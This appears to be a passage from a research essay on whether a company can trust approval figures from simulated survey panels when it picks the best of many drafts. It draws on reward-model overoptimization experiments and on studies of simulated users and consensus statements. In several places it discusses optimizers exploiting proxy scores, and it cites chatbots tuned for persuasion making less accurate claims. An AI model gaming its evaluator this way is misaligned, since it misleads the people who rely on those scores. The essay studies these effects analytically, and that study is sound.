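Another reply is that a large enough panel will average the errors away, but this works only for sampling noise. If the panel has k respondents and the model's own error has standard deviation σ_m, the variance of the total error is approximately

σ_e² = σ_m² + p · (1 − p) / k

where p is the simulated approval that an infinitely large panel would give. Only the second term shrinks as k grows. Take σ_m as 5 points, p as 50%, and fresh answers for each of the 1,000 drafts. A panel of 100 then produces an average selection gap of about 19 points, a panel of 1,000 about 12.3, and a panel of 10,000 about 11.5. Very small panels do make selection worse, but beyond a thousand or so respondents there is little left to gain.

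The rest of the error persists however many respondents are simulated, because they all come from the same model. If that model wrongly treats an ethics board as reassuring, a panel of 10,000 simulated respondents will repeat the mistake. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the real average is 0.4 and the simulated average is 0.6. As simulated respondents are added, the confidence interval narrows around 0.6, and from about 18 respondents it no longer contains 0.4. For a draft with 73% simulated and 61% real approval, an ordinary 95% interval would exclude the real figure once the panel had more than about 50 respondents. Reporting the result as "73%, plus or minus one point" would make it look more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

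Error that all the drafts share does less harm than error specific to each draft, because it doesn't change their order. If the panel's 5-point error is split as before, with 4 points shared and 3 specific to each draft, the winning draft out of 1,000 has real approval of about 64%, and the average gap between simulated and real approval falls from 11.5 points to 5. The company would still not know the shared error, which could easily add or subtract several points.

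Combining several language models could cancel some draft-specific error, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If two models each have a draft-specific error of 5 points and their errors are unrelated, averaging their scores reduces the gap at 1,000 drafts from 11.5 points to 6.6. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the gap is still 9.7 points. Chen and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in all four models they tested, which came from two model families. This makes unrelated errors an optimistic assumption, although it doesn't prove that the models would overrate the same drafts.

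## Comparison with reward-model overoptimization

The best measurements of a score rising while real quality falls come from experiments on reward models. A reward model, like a simulated panel, scores text in place of people, so the company might learn something about its panel from these experiments. How much it can learn depends on whether reward models and simulated panels make errors for the same reasons.

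### The 2022 experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured how far a reward model's score can rise before quality starts to fall. Measuring quality with people would have taken a huge number of judgements, so the researchers used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They defined quality as this model's score.

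The experiment had three steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was better. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
2. The researchers trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the outcomes. These were the proxies.
3. They optimized the language model's answers for a high proxy score and checked the results against the gold model.

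They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as the company does with its 1,000 drafts. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model over many steps so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers.

To measure the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model writes answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimization, then

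KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to about 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The average gain in gold score followed one of two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

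Here α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both differ between the two methods. In best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of one standard deviation of the gold score, at about 150 answers per prompt. The gain would fall to zero at about 24 million answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

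One of their prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score and also a good gold score. Among both 100 and 1,000 answers, the top answer was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a below-average gold score. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with an even higher gold score than "A sponge". The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and a single search can be much more erratic.

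Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart. They think β comes mostly from extremal Goodhart, because the search reaches text unlike anything the proxy was trained on. The company's 1,000 drafts with normally distributed errors are consistent with this explanation. Their real approval closely follows the best-of-n formula, with α at about 4.7 percentage points and β near zero, so approval never starts to fall as more drafts are compared.

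### How much search the data can support

The 2022 experiment showed that proxies trained on more comparisons held up better, but it did not produce a formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

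√min(log M, K)

Searching harder therefore helps only until K reaches about log M, after which the proxy doesn't contain enough information about people's preferences to identify anything better.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain can't exceed

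σ · √( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The proof has two parts. A search limited to a divergence of K can't reach answers that are on average more than σ√(2K) above the mean, however good its information. And M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, so the proxy can't identify good answers outside that set. The first part explains why quality rose in proportion to √K at the start of the 2022 curves.

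They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and searches of up to 8,192 answers. With error-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M without the square root did about equally well, so the exact shape of the relationship is less certain than those figures suggest. They again used a model in place of people and left human preferences to future work.

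If data are the limiting factor, raising M from a thousand to a million roughly doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Because the divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, the largest worthwhile search grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

### Matching the parts

The company's search has a counterpart for nearly everything in these experiments:

| Reward-model experiment | Company's search |
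|---|---|
| Gold reward model | The actual US public |
| Proxy reward model | The simulated panel |
| Gold score | Real approval, a(x) |
| Proxy score | Simulated approval, s(x) |
| Language model that writes answers | Program that writes drafts |
| Best-of-n selection | Keeping the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts |
| Labelled comparisons | No clear equivalent |

The last row means that the company can't use the 2026 formula to choose a safe search size. If the company built its panel with demographic prompts, no one compared drafts to build it, so M is zero. The bound would then also be zero, which would mean that the search could not improve on a random draft. That is surely too pessimistic, since GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished survey experiments without training on comparisons made for that purpose. The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict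 the quality of another, but a language model may have learned from many sources what people tend to like in a rule.

### Reasons a panel might hold up better

This broad training is probably the best reason to expect less overoptimization from a panel. A modern panel runs on a far larger model, trained on far more text, than the 2022 proxies. Each of those proxies was trained on at most 90,000 comparisons, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. In the main best-of-n and reinforcement-learning results, β fell smoothly as proxies got larger, which suggests that bigger models make fewer of the errors that reverse progress.

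But the proxies were trained on comparisons of answers from the same language model that the researchers later optimized, so they had at least learned to score its typical answers. A panel usually lacks this advantage, because one built from prompts may never have had feedback on the kind of draft it scores.

Drafts of a rule are also short enough for the company's staff to read, so they would throw out one as strange as the tornado answer. Gao and colleagues mention that optimized models in other experiments wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable, and the company could prevent that with a word limit. But reading the drafts offers little protection against something like the ethics-board promise. The text looks sensible, and the company is using a panel because its staff can't reliably predict the public's reaction.

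The most useful difference is that the company can measure its target directly by polling real people. A survey of 1,000 people would easily be precise enough to detect a 12-point selection gap. The company could then correct the figure it announces, but the survey wouldn't identify a better draft among the 999 the search rejected.

Collecting human judgements during the search could help with that. For reinforcement learning, the 2022 formula predicts that splitting the same total optimization into k rounds, and training a new proxy on fresh human judgements in each, adds β · d · log k to the final quality if α and β stay constant from round to round. Fresh judgements counteract the errors behind β, such as the one about the ethics board, but by this formula they don't reduce the regressional shortfall in α.

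### One model as writer and judge

The program that writes the drafts may use the same language model as the panel that scores them. The closest evidence on the effect of this is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), in which language models judged other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A judge that got a question wrong would mark the same wrong answer as correct. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

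For the company's drafts, the equivalent would be a language model that has learned to associate ethics boards with trustworthiness. That association could make the promise of an ethics board more common in the drafts and also raise its simulated approval. Using a different model to write the drafts might help, but only if that model had not learned the same association.

Reward-model experiments already include some of this effect. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the writer, the proxies and the gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture. They warn that their results might not transfer to people because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. If a proxy resembles its gold model more closely than it resembles people, the experiment will understate how poorly optimizing against the proxy works when people are the target.

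Using a larger language model to write the answers did not worsen overoptimization in that experiment. Answers from models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But the researchers tested only those two sizes, considered both models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and advised caution in extrapolating to models that could. Today's models are much more capable, and one that receives the panel's scores after each round might work out which phrases raise them.

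A panel of 1,000 simulated judges is no safer to optimize against than a single judge. The judges share one model's errors, so the panel behaves much more like a single proxy than like 1,000 independent judges.

### Errors that a search could exploit

An optimizer can exploit an error only if the error depends on the draft's content. Researchers have documented several errors in simulated respondents that inflate the winning draft's score, some of which could also rank the wrong draft first.

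Simulated answers usually vary too little. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit of 37 models simulating Lithuanian employees, the median model's answers to an item had 0.55 times the spread of the human answers on a work-performance questionnaire and 0.47 times on an engagement questionnaire. Each simulated employee's answers also varied less from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points compared with 1.19 for real employees. Bafna and colleagues found the same tendency in Baltimore, where the average variance of answers to a question, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 in the simulation and 0.10 in reality.

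Too little variation among simulated respondents can inflate approval even if their average opinion is right. Suppose people approve a draft when their feeling about it passes some threshold, and these feelings follow a normal distribution. A panel with the right average but half the real spread would report 71% approval for a draft with 61% real approval, and 60% for a draft with 55%. The better draft still ranks first, but its approval and its lead are both overstated.

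Simulated respondents also blur distinctions that people make. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether survey answers distinguished related ideas, such as different aspects of engagement at work. By a standard threshold, real employees' answers didn't separate a third of the pairs, while simulated employees' answers didn't separate 67% on average. The researchers describe this as a shift towards a single evaluative axis, meaning simulated answers depend more on a general impression of good or bad. An optimizer might exploit this by adding words such as "independent" and "transparent", which could improve the panel's impression of the whole draft without addressing people's objections.

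The models' tendency to agree with statements is a smaller problem. It was stronger than in people for 29 of the 37 models, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which models' survey answers changed with the order and labels of the options, which is more worrying for a search that edits wording. If a panel reacts to other superficial changes too, a program that tries enough of them will find some that raise the score but make no difference to people.

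Some errors involve particular groups. Pew's panel overstated Republican approval of the strikes on Iran by 26 points. If Republicans made up 30% of a panel, that error would add about 8 points to total approval. An optimizer could trigger such an error by including a phrase that the model associates with one party. The Baltimore panel predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for less time than White residents, by 0.41 standard deviations, but the real difference was 0.11 in the other direction.

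However, models don't exaggerate every group difference. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched a simulated employee between manager and non-manager, the answers shifted by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the employee's education had a smaller effect than the real difference, and changing gender had almost none. Stereotyping seems to be worst where party loyalty is involved, which could well matter for a rule about political questions.

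Simulated respondents also display too much knowledge, as the Baltimore and Pew panels did. A draft that refers to a specialist auditing standard might therefore raise the panel's approval but confuse the public. Nothing steers the program away from such references, because they don't lower simulated approval.

### Reactions to arguments

A long draft often includes reasons for its own provisions, so the simulated panel needs to react to arguments roughly as people do. Wali and Tayyab's test of simulated deliberation suggests it may not. Real voters' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points. Among simulated voters, it rose with GPT-5.1, hardly changed with DeepSeek V3, and fell by 1.04 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.36 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.42 with Llama 3.3 70B.

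If a simulated panel overreacts as much as the last three did, an optimizer can raise the panel's approval by adding arguments that would barely affect the public. The comparison isn't exact, because the real voters also joined moderated discussions and heard from experts, while the models only read the briefings. But this difference makes the models' large shifts harder to justify, since the voters moved much less even with those extra influences.

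Irrelevant text also moved the simulated voters. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated voters' hostility fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. No real voters read those articles, but it seems very unlikely that the articles would have moved them more than three times as far as the whole event did. An optimizer might therefore raise a draft's score by padding it.

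Wali and Tayyab think the models are conforming to a stereotype of the person they are simulating instead of reasoning from the text, though they acknowledge that the models' behavior alone can't establish this. Letting simulated voters see one another's responses did not reliably help. It reduced the number of items on which GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction from four of five to one, but it increased Gemini's shift from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift.

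### Whether pooling models would help

Pooling several language models cancels errors only if the models make different mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that they often make the same ones. In one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. In another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Upgrading every model in a pool could therefore make their errors less independent.

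Those questions have correct answers, unlike the question of whether someone approves of a draft. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, which is closer to an opinion, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating produces the same apparent error in every model. If the true correlation were 0.65, averaging two models would reduce the company's selection gap at 1,000 drafts from 11.5 points to only 9.9.

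Pooling simulated respondents did not help in a study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė. They averaged the answers of their 37 models for each employee and scored how well the result reproduced the structure of the human data, where 1 is a perfect match. The pooled answers scored 0.560, while the individual models scored between 0.586 and 0.814. The models resembled one another about as closely as they resembled people, with an average score of 0.730 between models and a median of 0.71 between a model and the human sample.

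They suggest that averaging kept the models' shared errors and removed the differences between respondents. Losing those differences may explain most of the poor result. The score depends heavily on how answers relate across people, and averaging 37 answers per person could distort those relationships even if the models' errors were unrelated. A company that only wants total approval needs much less of that detail. The result is a good reason not to pool models respondent by respondent, but it's weak evidence about averaging their approval figures.

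Wali and Tayyab's results are more encouraging for pooling, because the models erred in different directions. The average shift across the five models was −0.66, which misses the human shift by 0.45 points, while the individual models missed by 0.83 on average. Pooling would therefore have nearly halved the typical error, although DeepSeek alone came closer because it hardly shifted. Using several models is probably worthwhile, but the company can't count on their errors cancelling.

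### Whether it is the same problem

The winner's score is inflated for the same reason whether it comes from a reward model trained on comparisons or from a panel of 1,000 simulated Americans. The proof of the optimizer's curse assumes only a score, a true value and errors that average zero.

The later fall in quality is better described as a shared mechanism, in which a search reaches text that the scorer badly overrates and people dislike. Controlled experiments have shown this with reward models, and the documented errors of simulated respondents make it plausible for panels. But a fall in gold scores in those experiments is not evidence that optimizing against a particular panel would lower real approval, especially if the panel's largest errors are on popular drafts or are the same for all drafts.

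Quantitatively, the comparison is only an analogy, and the company can't apply α and β from the 2022 experiment to its panel. Gao and colleagues measured them in standard deviations of a gold model's score, for particular GPT-3 models, and the values changed with the proxy's size and training data. They also caution that the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization under different methods. A program that repeatedly edits its best drafts could therefore be at a very different point on its curve from a best-of-n search with the same divergence.

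Even the shape of the curve may be wrong for a panel. In the ethics-board example, real approval rose from an average of 50% to 54% for the best of 10 drafts, then fell to 48% for the best of 100. A best-of-n curve fitted to those figures would predict about 39% for the best of 1,000, but actual approval was 45% because it leveled off once nearly every winning draft contained the promise. To find the curve for its own panel, the company would have to run searches of several sizes and poll real people on the winners.

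## Proposals and systems tested on real people after optimization

Researchers have occasionally optimized something against simulated or predicted human responses and then tested the result on real people. None of these experiments exactly matches the company's search, but they are the most direct evidence of how such a search might turn out. Measuring the selection gap requires the winner's simulated and real approval in the same units. Published comparisons rarely report both, because most of the researchers wanted to know whether their system beat an alternative, not whether its predicted score was accurate.

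### Assistants trained against simulated users

The clearest failure is in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Suh, Raj and colleagues trained a small AI assistant on conversations with simulated users, then asked people whether it had improved. The experiment tests the company's problem only indirectly, because the simulated users were conversation partners rather than voters and two other language models scored the conversations.

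Suh and colleagues compared several simulators while keeping the starting assistant, the scoring models and the training method the same. The simplest simulator was a language model told to role-play a user with a given goal, such as getting a text shortened. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what users had typed in about 269,000 real conversations with chatbots. They trained one assistant against each simulator by reinforcement learning, using roughly 100,000 simulated conversations per assistant, and stopped at about the point where the score leveled off. The 100,000 conversations aren't comparable with the company's 1,000 drafts, because training changes an assistant gradually, while the company picks one finished text.

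Next, 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person saw replies from two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The simulated scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Win rate against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
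|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | n/a |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training against the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant about as much as the untrained version. The 95% interval for its win rate runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small real improvement is possible. The other assistant's interval, from 54.3% to 61.8%, is entirely above 50%.

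The two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-playing simulator (first column of scores), but people preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator in 57.3% of direct comparisons. A developer with only the role-playing simulator would have had no reason to choose the assistant people preferred.

The fine-tuned simulator separated them by nearly 10 points. So did a third simulator, which Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned on a different set of conversations and kept out of training. But even on these two simulators, the role-play-trained assistant scored about 12 points higher than the untrained one. Testing on a second simulator can show that a gain is partly specific to the first, but not how much of the gain people will notice.

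The scoring models may be part of the explanation, since an assistant can learn to score well without becoming more useful. But the same models scored both trained assistants, so they can't easily explain the difference between the two. Suh and colleagues attribute it to the role-playing simulator's unrealistic behavior. Language models playing users tend to be cooperative and predictable, while real users rephrase things confusingly, leave out information and get annoyed, so the assistant trained with the simulator had learned to handle a narrower range of people than it later met.

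These results cannot be used to compute a selection gap, because a score of 88.5 out of 100 and a win rate of 50.6% measure different things. WildBench, a benchmark of tasks from real conversations, allows a closer comparison. Three other language models judged the assistants' responses against checklists. The role-play-trained assistant beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time, and the other trained assistant beat it 68.4% of the time. The order was the same as among people, but the margins above 50% were 5.4 and 18.4 points, compared with 0.6 and 8.1 among people. The tasks also differed, so the use of model judges may not explain the whole discrepancy.

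### Better role-playing or better data

The role-playing simulator may have failed because its users were too simple, so Suh and colleagues tried more elaborate ones. They started each conversation with a real user's first message, and then also assigned personalities, such as an impatient user or one who makes frequent typing errors. On WildBench, the resulting assistant's win rate against the untrained one rose from 55.4% to 59.9% with the first change and to 61.3% with both, still lower than the 68.4% achieved with the fine-tuned simulator.

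A stronger language model didn't help the role-players much either. Replacing the original model with a newer one more than twice the size raised the win rate from 61.3% to 63.3%, which was not a significant improvement. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator by about the same factor raised its assistant's win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. These win rates come from model judges, and people did not test the extra versions. They still suggest that a company using demographic prompts can't count on the next model release to fix its panel, but that a larger model might be worth using if it is fine-tuned on data from real respondents.

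Optimization can still cause problems when the simulator is fine-tuned on human data. As training changes the assistant, its conversations become less like those the simulator learned from, and the simulated users may become unrealistic in ways the assistant can exploit. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or periodically retraining the simulator on conversations between people and the updated assistant. Both methods limit how far training can move from human data.

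Some developers avoid the problem by choosing a target that a program can check. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, trained assistants for tasks such as changing a customer's record under a company's rules. The reward depended on whether the database ended up in the correct state. The trained model completed 79.5% of the tasks on a benchmark called τ²-Bench, compared with 40.7% for the original model. The researchers warn that when another language model supplies the reward, an assistant may learn to hold convincing conversations without completing the task. The benchmark does not test what people like, and the method is little use to a company choosing a rule for its chatbot, because a program cannot check a database to see whether the public approves.

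### Statements chosen by predicted ratings

Generative social choice uses a language model to write statements and to predict who will agree with them. It is closer to the company's search and had a better outcome. To test it, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion. Each person answered several open questions, summarized their position in three sentences, and rated how well each of five example statements captured it, on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6).

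Before relying on GPT-4o's predictions, Fish and colleagues tested them on the example statements. GPT-4o received each person's written answers and ratings of four statements, and predicted their rating of the fifth. The average error was 0.93 levels. When two ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, and 83.3% of the time when both ratings were of the same statement. The second figure shows that it was doing more than recognizing which statements were popular.

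This is much better validation than agreement with old polls, because the test statements concerned the same topic, used the same scale and went to the same people. But no optimizer had selected them, so the error on the highest-scoring statement could be larger than 0.93 levels.

The program ran a small search for five statements, each representing a fifth of the participants. In every round, it grouped people with similar views, had GPT-4o write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings among the people not yet represented. According to the published procedure, it compared nine candidates in the first round and at most 31 in the fifth, because it could reuse rejected ones. For the company's drafts with normally distributed errors, searches of those sizes would still produce an average selection gap of about 5 to 7 points.

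A fresh sample of 100 residents then rated the five winning statements. Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 felt their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The average rating was 5.31, and only one person chose a level below "well".

That is a success with people who had no part in producing the statements. But the 84% counts each person's rating only for the statement that suited them best, or nearly best, so it doesn't measure approval of a single proposal. The average rating across all the statements in the survey was 2.74, which is below "well", and people who wanted abortion to be mostly illegal were very critical of the three statements that supported a right to it. A company has to adopt one rule for everybody, so it can't match each user with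 the draft they like.

The search also accounts for only a small part of this result. The same 100 people rated five statements that GPT-4o had written in a single step after reading all the original participants' answers, without comparing candidates. After the same kind of matching, 78 people felt represented "excellently" or better, six fewer than with the search's statements, and the average rating was 5.15, which was 0.16 levels lower. These are modest differences in a sample of this size. The search did reduce the size of the largest group that would have jointly done better with a statement from the other set. By the measure Fish and colleagues used, that group had five people, compared with nine for the statements written in one step.

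A selection gap can't be calculated here either. The original participants never saw the winning statements, so there are no real ratings to compare with their predicted ones. The new participants' ratings can't substitute, because they came from different people and were collected only after the favorable matching.

### Small searches with and without human ratings

Fish and colleagues also tested whether choosing from more candidate statements would help, but this time they evaluated the statements using only GPT-4o's predictions. They drew 1,000 groups of four participants and scored each statement by the lowest rating GPT-4o predicted for any group member. A single generated statement beat all four participants' own statements 61.1% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote four candidates and selected the best using its own predictions, the figure rose to 79.0%.

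The predicted rise of almost 18 points is large for such a small search, but an unknown part of it is prediction error, because the same predictions were used to choose the winner and to measure its success.

Real people gave the final ratings for Bakker and colleagues' earlier system, which picked the best of 16 candidates. According to Fish and colleagues, it reached 78% on a comparison of generated statements with those written by other members of the group. Fish and colleagues' own statements reached 87.2% on a similar comparison, but that figure is based on predicted ratings. The 9-point difference can't be read as a selection gap, because the systems used different language models, topics and amounts of information about each person. Bakker and colleagues had also discarded about a third of their participants for rating inconsistently.

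The Habermas Machine, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), applies a related method to group discussion. It predicts how each member would rank a set of candidate statements and combines the rankings with a voting rule. Participants can criticize the result, and the system then revises it. Fish and colleagues report that participants preferred its statements to those that human mediators proposed.

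This is good evidence that a search guided by predicted preferences can find text that people like, because the mediators' statements are a demanding comparison and the judges belonged to the groups concerned. It doesn't establish that the predicted ratings were accurate in absolute terms. For example, if 61% of a group would approve of the machine's statement and 55% of the mediator's, the machine's statement would win even with a predicted approval of 73%.

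### A rule that simulated players and real people voted on

One experiment comes even closer to the company's plan because it optimized a rule for simulated votes and then held real votes. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play an online investment game in which players started with unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund. A redistribution rule determined how much of the proceeds each player received.

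The researchers trained simulated players to imitate the people's recorded behavior and used reinforcement learning to find a rule that those players would vote for. New groups of people then tried that rule and a human-designed alternative, and most voted for the AI's rule. It partly made up for the unequal starting amounts and gave less to players who contributed little of what they had.

This result counts against the claim that optimizing for simulated approval generally backfires. Reinforcement learning can search much more intensively than a comparison of a few drafts, and people still liked what it found. But the search had less room for strange solutions, because a rule in this game could only turn starting amounts and contributions into payments. It could not win votes with an appealing phrase like the ethics-board promise. The voters had also experienced the effects of both rules,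 while someone answering a poll about a chatbot has usually just read a description.

A majority over an alternative is again not enough to calculate a selection gap. A researcher would have to compare the share of simulated players who voted for the final rule with the share of real players who voted for it in the same matchup.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how persuasive a chatbot's reply would be, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of several candidates. They measured how far the conversations moved real people's opinions, and found that choosing replies this way made the conversations more persuasive. Across the project, though, the methods that increased persuasion tended to make the chatbots' claims less accurate.

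Their target was a change of opinion, not approval, but the company could run into the same side effect if an optimized draft includes its own justification. A search for approval might favor a persuasive but misleading explanation of the rule, and people could then approve of the rule in a survey while misunderstanding what it does. Simulated and real approval would match, but neither would show how people would feel once they understood the rule.

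### Optimized statements that only models have judged

Polling people is slow, so some later work uses a second model to evaluate the winning proposals. In 2025, Boehmer, Fish and colleagues introduced PROSE, a successor to the first generative social choice system. PROSE needs only unstructured text about each person. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 participants in an online discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. For each dataset, PROSE generated a set of statements within a limit on total length.

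They acknowledge that people's own ratings would have been the ideal test but were not feasible for these datasets. They say that judging PROSE by its own predictions would "unfairly favor" it, so they used a separate prompt that had GPT-4o reason step by step before rating each statement from 1 to 6. PROSE's average ratings on the four datasets were between 3.39 and 3.87, while four simpler methods scored between 2.54 and 3.28. PROSE's advantage was smallest on the reviews of an obesity drug, where it averaged 3.39 and statements that GPT-4o had written without seeing any reviews averaged 3.15. That difference was not quite significant.

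Using a separate judge is clearly better than reporting the score that the search maximized, because it removes any error that the two prompts don't share. But both prompts used GPT-4o, so any errors they shared would inflate PROSE's result. Boehmer, Fish and colleagues also found a relatively low correlation between the two sets of ratings. If both sets followed people's preferences closely, they would also agree closely with each other. At least one must therefore be a fairly poor guide to those preferences, and there is no way to know which without human ratings.

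Their theoretical results clarify what sort of accuracy would be enough. Suppose that every prediction is within β of the truth. With x̂ again as the optimizer's pick and x* as the draft people would like best, this gives

a(x̂) ≥ s(x̂) − β ≥ s(x*) − β ≥ a(x*) − 2β

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest score. If the panel were within 3 points on every draft, the winner could be at most 6 points less popular than the best draft. Boehmer, Fish and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for representing groups, with a shortfall of 2β when the statement-writing step adds no errors. They also prove that no algorithm relying on such predictions can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

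β is a limit on the largest prediction error, so the average error of 0.93 rating levels in the abortion study can't replace it. Even if no prediction in that study had been off by more than one level, the guarantee would still have allowed a shortfall of two levels out of a range of six. In simulations with random errors, shortfalls were much smaller than the guarantee permits. An optimizer that selects for errors might produce shortfalls closer to the permitted maximum.

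Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, take the search down to the level of single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. A language model stands in for each participant, either through a prompt containing the person's opinion or through fine-tuning. The participant's utility for a statement X is, apart from a scaling factor,

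U_i(X) = Σ log π_i(a_t)

where π_i(a_t) is the probability that participant i's model gives to the token a_t after the preceding text. The program looks for the statement that maximizes the lowest utility in the group. It does so by extending several promising beginnings at once or by looking a few tokens ahead.

Blair and Larson report that their search improves the worst-off agent's alignment with the statement, compared with methods including the Habermas Machine. The agents are language models standing in for people, so the improvement is evidence that the search works on the models. Showing that the least satisfied person is happier too would require human ratings.

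That check would be useful because every term in the sum is negative or zero, so a longer statement tends to have a lower utility regardless of its content. A statement of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a utility of about −35, while one of 30 tokens with a probability of 0.4 each has about −27. Unless the search corrects for length, it could choose the second statement for being short, even though the participant's model assigns each of its tokens a lower probability. People might welcome a shorter statement, but they might also notice that it left out the point they cared about.

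### Why some searches worked

The successes differ most consistently from the failure in their use of human data from the same task. Koster and colleagues' simulated players had learned from people playing the same game, and Fish and colleagues' predictions drew on each participant's own views and ratings. Bakker and colleagues trained their reward models on people's ratings of candidate statements. The role-playing simulator had no comparable data. Suh and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that such data matters, because they changed only the simulator. The other experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause.

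A company's panel built from demographic prompts is similar to the role-playing simulator. The company could make it more like the successful cases by having real people rate some of its drafts and giving those ratings to the model. This would cost more than a purely simulated search, but much less than polling the public on all 1,000 drafts.

Limited search probably helped as well, though the evidence is weaker. Bakker and colleagues compared 16 statements at a time, and Fish and colleagues at most 31. But the assistant that people preferred in Suh and colleagues' experiment had about as much training as the one that failed, and Koster and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. A good simulator can evidently remain reliable under a fair amount of optimization, at least where the form of the answer is restricted or the simulator was trained on many similar cases.

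Human involvement before the final test is another possible reason. In the Habermas Machine, participants' criticisms of one statement shape the next, so participants can raise objections that the predictions missed. Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard after the statements are chosen. Participants would vote on the chosen statements alongside their own and could reject the program's selection if it left a large enough group unrepresented. The pilot didn't include this vote, so the vote can't explain the pilot's success.

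These successes are compatible with the argument against trusting the 73% figure. The human tests mostly measure whether the optimized version is better than something else, and the company's winning draft could easily pass such a test even if its announced approval were 12 points too high.

None of these experiments compares predicted and real approval at several search sizes, so they can't show whether the gap between the two grows with search size, as the statistics of selection imply, or at what size real approval would start to fall. Fish and colleagues vary the search size by comparing one candidate with the best of four, but that comparison has no human ratings. Suh and colleagues have human ratings only for the end of training, so an earlier version of the role-play-trained assistant might have been better than the final one.

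## What validation would justify relying on simulated approval

To justify announcing 73%, the company needs human answers about drafts that its own optimizer selected, from a search as large as the one it plans to use. Other evidence leaves out the step that inflates the figure. The quantity to measure is the average selection gap at that search size,

G(n) = E[ s(x̂_n) − a(x̂_n) ]

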